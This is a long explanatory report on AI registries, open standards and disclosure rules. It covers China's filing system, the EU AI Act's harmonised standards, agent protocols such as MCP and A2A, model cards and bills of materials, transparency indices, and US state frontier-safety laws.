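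Scholars have disagreed about whether the system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Zhang wrote that many companies now only register their security assessments and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan thought regulators were running something closer to a licensing regime, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan seems to be right about products open to the public, because officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline, which is all that a licensing authority needs to be able to do. A licensing system can grant many licences, so the acceptance of more than a thousand services does not count against this view.

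The public learns little from this process. The CAC publishes the name, provider, purpose and number of each registered algorithm in Word files that readers have to download and combine. Even so, a careful reader could have found DeepSeek in the June 2024 batch, seven months before its model became famous.

### Europe's database and registers of government AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. Whether a system belongs in the database depends on its use, so a general language model does not, but a product that uses one to mark exams probably does. McKernon and colleagues regard the database as mainly a contact directory.

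The developer has to register before putting the system on the market, but no official has to approve the entry. The demanding part is the conformity assessment, a separate check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which the developer often carries out itself. The law establishes the database. The duty to use it was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues (2023) have updated their paper *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* since the Act passed, and still found the details of the database undeveloped.

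Britain's register does not require tools to be approved. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. Nobody reviews the records, and a department that fails to publish one can still use its tool. The requirement had some effect. Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten tools in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Anyone can search the records, which is a large improvement on China's Word files.

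| | Who files | Who can read the entries | Does release depend on acceptance? | What follows from not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie proposal | Developers of models above GPT-4's level | Government | No, but the office can strike a model off | Nobody may deploy or use the model |
| *AI Model Registries* | Developers above set thresholds | Government; the public can check whether a model is listed | No | Fines for developers and business users |
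| China's filing system | Providers of services open to the public | Regulator; the public sees a short summary | Yes, in practice | No launch, removal, fines |
| EU database | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Mostly the public | No; a separate assessment comes first | Fines |
| UK register | Central government bodies | The public | No | No formal penalty |

Many governments now keep registers of the AI they use, and comparing these shows how compatible registers from different countries are. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They report 17 registers, although the 120 pairs they compare correspond to 16. They sorted the registers' questions into 23 common fields. For each pair of registers, they then divided the number of fields that both have by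 the number that at least one has. The average was 0.53, which is what two registers with twelve fields each would score if they shared about eight.

The fields that match across registers mostly cover basic facts. Every register names the system and the organisation responsible for it, and most describe the system and its stage of development. Only the Dutch and American registers have a field for risks, and only the American one has a field for how a person can appeal. A computer could merge these registers into one list of systems and the organisations responsible for them, but it could not compare how dangerous the systems are, because most registers don't record risks.

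A register can include many fields and still have many left blank. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in an average of 55% of those available. Argentina's covers five, and all are filled in. Registers that started within two years of each other were barely more alike than the rest, so governments are not clearly moving towards a common form.

Das and Guha also looked for the same systems in different lists, but could match only 9 of the 1,507 records in the Dutch register to the 168 Dutch records in a European collection. They may have missed some matches, because the lists share no identifiers and use different names and descriptions. A registry of frontier models would be easier in one respect, as it would cover a few well-known developers rather than thousands of public bodies.

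### What a global registry would need

Countries would first have to agree on what counts as one model. They could count each family of versions, as McKernon and colleagues define it, as one model, but the 20% margin is only a suggestion, and a country concerned about a particular danger might want every version listed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's confidential database of nuclear material is an encouraging precedent, though uranium is easier to track than models because inspectors can weigh it.

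They would also need mutual recognition, meaning that registration in one country counts in another. McKernon and colleagues hope for this, and think countries might eventually share a single registry. Mutual recognition should be fairly easy when registration is only a notice, because a country that accepts another's entry accepts only a set of facts. It gets much harder once registration means approval. Chinese rules expect chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and it is hard to imagine the US government treating a Chinese filing number as proof that a model is safe to release. The Chinese government would have as little reason to rely on secret American tests.

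A global registry of *approved* models would therefore need a body to decide which models to approve, and governments would have to let it overrule them on a technology they regard as vital to their security. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed avoiding this by having an international organisation certify countries, which would regulate the models themselves. The organisation would check whether each country's oversight met agreed standards. Other countries could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would spare the organisation from judging a new model every few weeks, but it would have to judge governments, and refusing to certify the United States or China would be politically difficult.

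### A common format for national registers

Buckley and colleagues assume that countries will continue to disagree. They propose that each country keep its own register and rules but write its records in a shared open format. The national AI offices would fund and govern a technical foundation that would maintain the format and have no say over any country's policy.

Each developer and each system would get an identifier that works in every register. Finance already has a similar system for companies, in which a global foundation leaves local bodies to issue the codes. The format would also allow national additions, as XBRL, a format for company accounts, does. A Chinese register could then have a field for blocked keywords without requiring anyone else to fill it in. Das and Guha arrive at much the same design from their own data, with a small core that every register shares and optional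 modules on matters such as risk and appeals.

The central part of a record would be an AI card, a structured summary of how the system did on standard tests for its intended use. Buckley and colleagues imagine two systems that screen job applicants. The cards show that one uses race directly, while the other uses postcodes that stand in for race. Buyers and software could both detect the difference at once. To stop developers from training systems specifically for the tests, the AI office would run some tests automatically on questions the developer has never seen.

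They expect public pressure to do much of the enforcing, as it has with cars. Manufacturers entered cars with anti-lock brakes in crash-test programmes to earn better ratings, and regulators later made the brakes compulsory. Buckley and colleagues warn against compulsory licensing, which they think would mainly keep out small developers. The comparison with cars is weaker for the worst dangers, because a driver benefits from good brakes, while the buyer of a chatbot has little reason to pay more for one that will not help a stranger attack a power grid. The cards also depend on agreed measures, which Guha and colleagues found to be scarce.

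Countries could adopt a common format without agreeing on whether to require permission. Each AI office could still decide which tests to require, what to publish and whether a bad result keeps a system off the market. The five-person company could write one record and send it both to a country that treats it as a notice and to one where an official has to accept it.

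## How open standards are written and how they gain force

Somebody has to write a common format for model records, and developers need a reason to use it. Standards bodies differ widely in who may take part and who can read the finished standard. Even a free standard may have no users, so how a standard becomes binding matters as much as how a committee writes it.

### From a proposal to a conformity test

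Suppose the five-person company with the hospital letters wants every hospital's purchasing software to fetch model disclosures the same way. It would need a protocol, and the obvious place to propose one is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF writes many of the internet's basic protocols, and in 2025 it set up a group on how websites can state their preferences about AI.

One of the five writes a draft and posts it for free on the IETF's website. If enough people care about the problem, the IETF forms a working group with a public mailing list that anyone can join. The IETF has no formal members and doesn't decide by vote. The group's chairs look for rough consensus, which means the group has considered and answered every technical objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. Under the IETF's guidance, a hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus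 if the five have found a real flaw.

The draft then goes to the whole IETF for comment and to a steering group for approval, and the IETF publishes it free of charge as a "proposed standard". It can become a full internet standard later, once independent programs have used it successfully with each other. The IETF does not certify anyone, but if the company's file breaks the protocol's rules, the hospital's software fails to read it and somebody complains.

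That tests only the format, so a file with an invented error rate could still pass. To agree on how to measure dose errors, the company would more likely turn to ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that jointly publish many computing standards. Only national standards bodies can be members, one for each country, so the company would ask its own to propose the standard and to name one of the five as an expert. If other countries agree to take part, a working group writes drafts and the national bodies vote on them. ISO and the IEC usually sell the finished text. A separate certification company can then audit the developer against the standard and issue a certificate.

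The main European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work in much the same way. National bodies may consult the public at the proposal stage, as BSI, the British body, did on *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The experts then draft in private until an "enquiry", when outsiders can comment through their national body. According to CEN (2025), 31 national bodies, or 91%, have an online platform for this. After the final vote, every national body has to adopt the text unaltered as a national standard.

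| | IETF | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, as an individual | Experts named by national bodies | Experts named by national bodies, plus some EU-funded interest groups |
| How a text passes | Rough consensus, then a steering group | Votes of national bodies | Public enquiry, then normally a vote of national bodies |
| Who can read the drafts | Anyone | Mainly participants | Participants; others at the enquiry |
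| Price of the final text | Free | Usually sold | Usually sold |
| Patents | Participants disclose those they know of | Owners may license free or for a reasonable fee | Owners may license free or for a reasonable fee |

Strictly speaking, a standard is not open if its text costs money and using it may require patent fees. Most standards that governments rely on for AI are of this kind, so the argument for open standards often relies on documents that are only partly open.

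### Four ways a standard comes to bind

The simplest way for a standard to gain force is through market adoption. Nobody has to use the web's protocols, but a site that ignores them can't reach visitors. This works best for standards that connect systems, because each new user makes the standard more valuable to the others. Companies have less reason to adopt a standard for disclosing error rates, since one with a high error rate gains nothing by doing so.

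Large buyers can give a standard force through procurement. A hospital can refuse to consider any model that lacks a disclosure in the standard form, and a government can do the same for all its purchases. A label showing that a system meets a standard may achieve little if no one uses it or checks up on it. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, studied an international standard that recognises open technology of public benefit and found that no AI system had yet been recognised under it. They recommend tying decisions on funding, procurement and renewal to regular reports on outcomes, not only to the first award of the label.

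Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials review each finished standard and put it forward for citation in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that it does. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

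American states have experimented more with reduced liability. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies sued over a data breach a defence if their security programme followed a recognised framework, such as ISO's information security standards. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially follows a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The danger is that a weak standard shields companies from liability to the people they harm.

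### Whether people may read the standards that bind them

It seems odd that people should have to buy a standard when following it has legal effects. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of copyright, and a lower EU court backed it in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so an overriding public interest justified disclosing them (Euronews, 2024).

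The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or forbid anyone to sell them. In the European Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling gives nobody a right to see the drafts, the minutes or the experts' contributions. Because the text is final by then, the ruling helps companies that have to follow a standard far more than patient groups that wanted to change it.

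### The standards for the AI Act

The AI Act is an example of a law that depends on standards that don't yet exist. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, covering matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, and how companies check their systems. The committee responsible, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021 and hoped to finish in two years rather than the usual three to five, according to CEN-CENELEC's slides *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*.

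The committee missed the deadline, and the Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025. Slides that JTC 21 prepared for the Council of the EU give August 2026, which the committee also missed.

One difficulty was that Europe could not simply adopt existing standards. ISO and the IEC had published a standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's rule on quality management because it defines risk differently. ISO broadly treats risk as anything that might affect whether an organisation meets its objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore manage risk very well by ISO's definition and still neglect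 the harms the Act covers. When about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, they also found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well at the public enquiry could skip the final vote, leaving the committee to deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A text could therefore gain legal force with known objections unanswered, which is nearly the reverse of the IETF's rule.

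The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was about 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set. The other standards were still in development in October. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for enquiry only in May.

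EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work, including who is responsible for what, how to control changes and which documents to keep. A certificate of good management gives a hospital some reason to trust a supplier, but it does not show how often the supplier's model gets a dose wrong. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

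The delay changed the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start depend on whether support such as harmonised standards was available. This would have been awkward, because companies subject to the rules help to write the standards, and slow drafting would have postponed their obligations. The final law set fixed dates instead. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

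The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the change. The law entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the old deadline. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time.

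None of this work covers general-purpose models as such, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice, which it presents as comparable to a standard, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity. Europe therefore has no harmonised standard, even in draft, for the models that Altman wanted to license in 2023.

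### The argument for shared protocols

Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal for a registry, trusts protocols more than committees of this sort. He runs the AI Disclosures Project with the economist Ilan Strauss at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. The argument starts from the early web, where anyone could set up a site, write a browser or start a search engine without permission because everybody used the same few protocols. O'Reilly has long called this an "architecture of participation", a design that lets people add parts to a system they don't own.

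AI could develop around closed platforms or shared protocols. If each big developer runs its own closed platform, a small company has to build a separate connection to each one and accept the owner's terms. With a shared protocol, it can reach all of them through one connection. O'Reilly and Strauss want disclosures to work similarly. They compare them to accounting standards, which produce reports for regulators and also give investors, lenders and managers a common language that they use all the time. On this view, businesses that build on a model should routinely exchange information about it, and regulators could use the same information.

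Two protocols for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, are a good test of how open standards gain force. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It sets out how an AI application connects to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a hospital's appointment system. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April, so Anthropic's main rivals had backed MCP within about five months. By comparison, JTC 21 took more than five years from its founding to its first harmonised standard. When Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP in December 2025, it counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to an AI application) and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for developers. MCP is widely used, even though downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the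 same kit repeatedly.

In April 2025, Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. More than 50 companies supported it at launch. The figures for A2A mostly count supporters, which is weaker evidence of use, since a company can endorse a protocol and never use it.

Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many open-source projects. Google transferred A2A in June 2025. MCP went to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up. The fund's board decides on money and membership, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. A2A started at the Linux Foundation with a steering committee drawn from large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anyone may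 propose a change to either protocol. But MCP spread before it had much of an open process, and one company had made the basic choices.

The evidence from MCP for O'Reilly's argument is mixed. A small company can write one MCP server and offer its tool to users of every major model. But the AI Disclosures Project's own study of MCP found that activity was concentrated in a small share of the servers. A developer can also support the protocol but keep its users' chat histories to itself, which makes it hard for customers to leave.

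Neither protocol does much for accountability. When an application connects to an MCP server, the two exchange names, version numbers and lists of what each can do. The server describes its tools and may mark a tool as able to delete data, for example. The specification warns against relying on these marks unless the server is trusted. It also tells developers to get users' consent before a tool runs, but states that the protocol can't enforce this. No required field covers who trained the model, what data it was trained on, or how it performed in tests.

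A2A goes a little further by having each agent publish an "agent card" with its name, its skills and how to log in. The card can also name the organisation behind the agent and carry a digital signature, which shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. The five-person company could probably add its dose-error rate to its card, because A2A allows extensions. But nobody has to publish such figures, and software that doesn't support the extension would ignore them.

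The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports the claim that open standards can spread faster than permission-based systems, but only for standards that make a product more useful to its owner. The EU's experience is a better guide to standards that mainly impose duties.

### Wheeler's agency

MCP also supports Tom Wheeler's complaint that industry standards don't address technology's effects on people. In the Brookings essay, he praised these standards for keeping up with the technology, but he wanted behavioural standards as well as technical ones. Behavioural standards would limit a technology's effects and leave its design to the developer, just as a building code can require a house to survive an earthquake without specifying how to drive a nail.

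Wheeler proposed a federal agency that would choose a problem, bring industry and civil society together to write a standard for it, and approve the result. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" and kept its standards and agency but dropped the licence.

The European system is the closest existing example of what Wheeler proposes. The Commission chooses the problem, a committee with industry and civil society writes the text, and the Commission decides whether to give it legal force. The delays over the AI Act count against Wheeler's hope that the process would be quick, though he could reply that an agency with its own experts and the power to set binding rules would have more leverage over a slow committee. His proposal also weakens the claim that open standards don't depend on one authority's judgement, because someone has to decide which text has legal force.

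### Capture by large companies

The most serious objection to relying on open standards is that big companies can write them to suit themselves. In August 2007, for example, about twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined a Swedish committee just before it voted on making Microsoft's document format an ISO standard. A Microsoft employee had offered some of them marketing help if they took part. Sweden's standards body annulled the vote, officially because one company had voted twice, but ISO approved the format the following year.

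Evidence about JTC 21's membership is less clear. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that about 55% worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may cover different people, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients.

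Outsiders can't settle the matter because the questionnaire's results are on the committee's private online platform. The list of members there gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the employer. A code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about who said what. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that anyone interested could apply to join through a national body and see the documents that way. This is an odd answer to a request for transparency, because it offers access only to people willing to take part in the work.

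Taking part requires a lot of staff time, even where the seat is free. If one of the company's five people spent a day a week on a standard, the company would give up 4% of its working time, perhaps for years, whereas Microsoft would hardly notice. The EU partly offsets this imbalance with grants averaging about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind, not just AI: €1.65 million for small businesses' representatives, €1.37 million for consumers' representatives, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The Commission accepts that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

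The money does seem to buy some influence. The small businesses' organisation chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the consumers' organisation contributed to EN 18286 from the start. This suggests that large companies do not fully control the committee, although chairing a working group does not give an organisation the staff to write its drafts.

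Patents give large companies another kind of power. In the 1990s the chip designer Rambus sat on a committee setting standards for computer memory while seeking patents on technology those standards would use, and it later demanded royalties from manufacturers. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled against Rambus in 2006, but a court threw out the ruling two years later because the agency had not proved harm to competition. Disclosure rules like the IETF's are meant to prevent such surprises, but they don't cap royalties or bind patent owners who don't take part. A2A's copyright licence includes free use of contributors' patents, but it also can't bind anyone who never contributed.

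Most proposed remedies start with openness. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents published, and wants consultants to name their clients. It also asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and their expertise with them. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody and cost almost nothing.

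The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the matter on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the work and reviews each standard before approving it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways of doing so.

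Governments could also fund more seats for small companies and the public, or compensate standards bodies for no longer selling their texts. They could refuse to give legal force to any standard that requires patent royalties, much as the main standards body for the web already asks its participants to license their patents free. In Europe, the Parliament or a member state can object to a harmonised standard after it has been cited. The Commission can also write "common specifications" if a committee delivers an inadequate standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission said it had no plans to do so for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

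## Standard disclosures about models and training data

Developers can already describe a model in a standard form without waiting for JTC 21. Researchers proposed the best-known formats in 2018 and 2019, machine-readable versions followed in 2023 and 2024, and all are free to use. Most developers leave large parts of them blank, but several governments now legally require some of the missing information.

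### Model cards, datasheets and bills of materials

A model card is a short document that sets out what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019. They wanted developers to break test results down by group and condition, because a good average can hide a bad result for, say, people with darker skin. A year earlier, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets for datasets, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet covers why and how someone collected the data, what is in it, how they cleaned it and who maintains it.

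Model cards and datasheets are mostly prose, so a hospital with forty models can't easily search them. Software companies had a similar problem with the components in their programs, and addressed it with the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. When a component turns out to have a flaw, a buyer can search these lists to find every product that contains it.

Two widely used formats for these lists now cover AI. CycloneDX, which the security non-profit OWASP maintains, added models in 2023. It more or less turns the model card into a set of fields, such as the model's task, its datasets, its test results for particular groups and its known limitations. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added AI and datasets in 2024. It gives each dataset its own record and links that record to models with relationships such as "trained on" or "tested on", so several models trained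 on the same data can share one record.

Suppose the five-person company calls its discharge-letter model PlainLetter. With the field names put into plain English, its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | PlainLetter 1.2 |
| Supplier | The company, with an address for reporting faults |
| Fingerprint | A long number computed from the weights, which changes if anyone alters them |
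| Built on | OpenBase 7B, version 3, an open-weight language model |
| Trained on | 180,000 discharge letters from three hospitals, 2019–2024 |
| Personal data | Yes; software removed names and staff checked a sample |
| Intended use | Rewriting letters in plain English for adult patients |
| Unsuitable for | Children's doses; answering patients' questions |
| Tested on | 2,000 other letters from the same three hospitals |
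| Letters with a wrong dose | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| The same, for letters listing ten or more medicines | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |
| Outside audit | None |

A hospital considering buying the model should pay close attention to the 2.5% figure. If half of its letters list ten or more medicines, it can expect a wrong dose in about 1.4% of all its letters, nearly twice the headline rate. Without such a record, the hospital would have to find this out itself. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public bodies, warns that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the supplier to the buyer.

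A researcher might care more that the test letters came from the same three hospitals as the training letters, because the model may have learned those hospitals' habits and could do worse on letters from other hospitals. The sample is also small. With 16 errors, the true error rate for letters like these could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.3%.

The line about the base model is probably the most useful one for a regulator. If OpenBase turns out to confuse milligrams with micrograms, the regulator can search for every product whose record names it. An inspector can then use the fingerprint to check that a hospital is running the version the record describes.

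Neither format requires a developer to fill in much. A CycloneDX entry for a model is valid with only a type and a name, and SPDX lets a developer answer the question about sensitive personal information with "no assertion". PlainLetter's record could pass a format check with most of its rows missing.

### How much developers fill in

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually described the training, but they often skipped the section on environmental impact and the two that customers need most, limitations and test results. The team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, so good documentation may increase downloads.

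The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have published since 2023, is the fullest measure of what the largest developers disclose. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each on which a company disclosed enough. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, and 36 cover what happens after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the evidence on the other six, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

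The average score on the index was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. They often published test results, but with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which can inflate the results.

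The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can refuse a product with too little documentation. Publishing a model's weights is a less reliable sign that a company is open about everything else. Among companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the sharp fall in 2025 comes from changes in method, as the team revised many indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The improvement in 2024 also came largely from a new procedure, in which companies wrote reports for the index and disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each.

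But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the best. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6. No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether companies keep their promises. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

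The companies in the study scored lowest on securing model weights. They could earn points for published evidence of cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged only about half of the available points.

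A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements and may have good reasons to keep some of them secret. Some of the signatories also do little model development. But outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such commitments, companies should report what they have done. IBM scored zero here and 95 on the later index, which shows how heavily these scores depend on what the researchers ask.

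### Laws on model documentation and training data

The European Union has made parts of the model card compulsory. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for officials, give a shorter version to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The code of practice includes a standard form for the documentation. *MÖVE* turns the code's requirements into a matrix for comparing how well developers document their models. Most of the form is for officials and business customers, so the public may see only the training data summary.

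The Commission's template for the summary asks developers to describe their main data sources and list the web domains from which they took the most content. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume. Smaller ones list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper may find its site on the list, but it won't learn which articles the developer used. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence must still provide the summary. The Act exempts them from most of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

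The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission only gained the power to impose it on 2 August 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge how well this works. The five-person company would probably not count as a developer of a general-purpose model, because under the Commission's guidelines it would generally have to retrain a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

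California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers much smaller developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* summarises it as requiring developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, and again before they release a substantial modification. The duty began in January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must disclose where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether it included copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it.

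The law has no size threshold, so the five-person company would have to comply if a Californian hospital put PlainLetter on its patient website. If only the hospital's medical staff used it, the company would be exempt, because the law does not count them as members of the public.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so officials would have to enforce it through general consumer-protection law. In the first major challenge to the law, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop it, arguing that it took the company's trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. The law requires only a "high-level summary", which a careful lawyer can write so that it reveals very little to competitors or the public.

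### The frontier-safety laws of three states

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that mainly requires disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as a choice of transparency over control, made in the belief that the information will be useful for later policy.

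*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a short report when releasing it, with basic facts such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions. The report can be a model card.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do if it could, and how they secure unreleased weights. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

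SB 53 requires large developers to write their own frameworks, follow them, and make no materially false statements about doing so, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to these requirements.

New York and Illinois have adopted much the same rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

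| | Who is covered | What developers must publish | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Summary of training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public, of any size | Summary of datasets | None of its own | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Report on each model; large developers add a safety framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
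| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, plus results of a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. An earlier text of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let software compare them. It would also bar them from developing or operating a frontier model in Illinois without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, a requirement close to a registry.

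These laws have a lot in common with rules elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine would have developers assess and reduce their models' risks and publish a safety framework. The EU's code applies to more models than any of the state laws and covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS also found that the toughest American bills had failed, while those that became law were close to what the companies already did.

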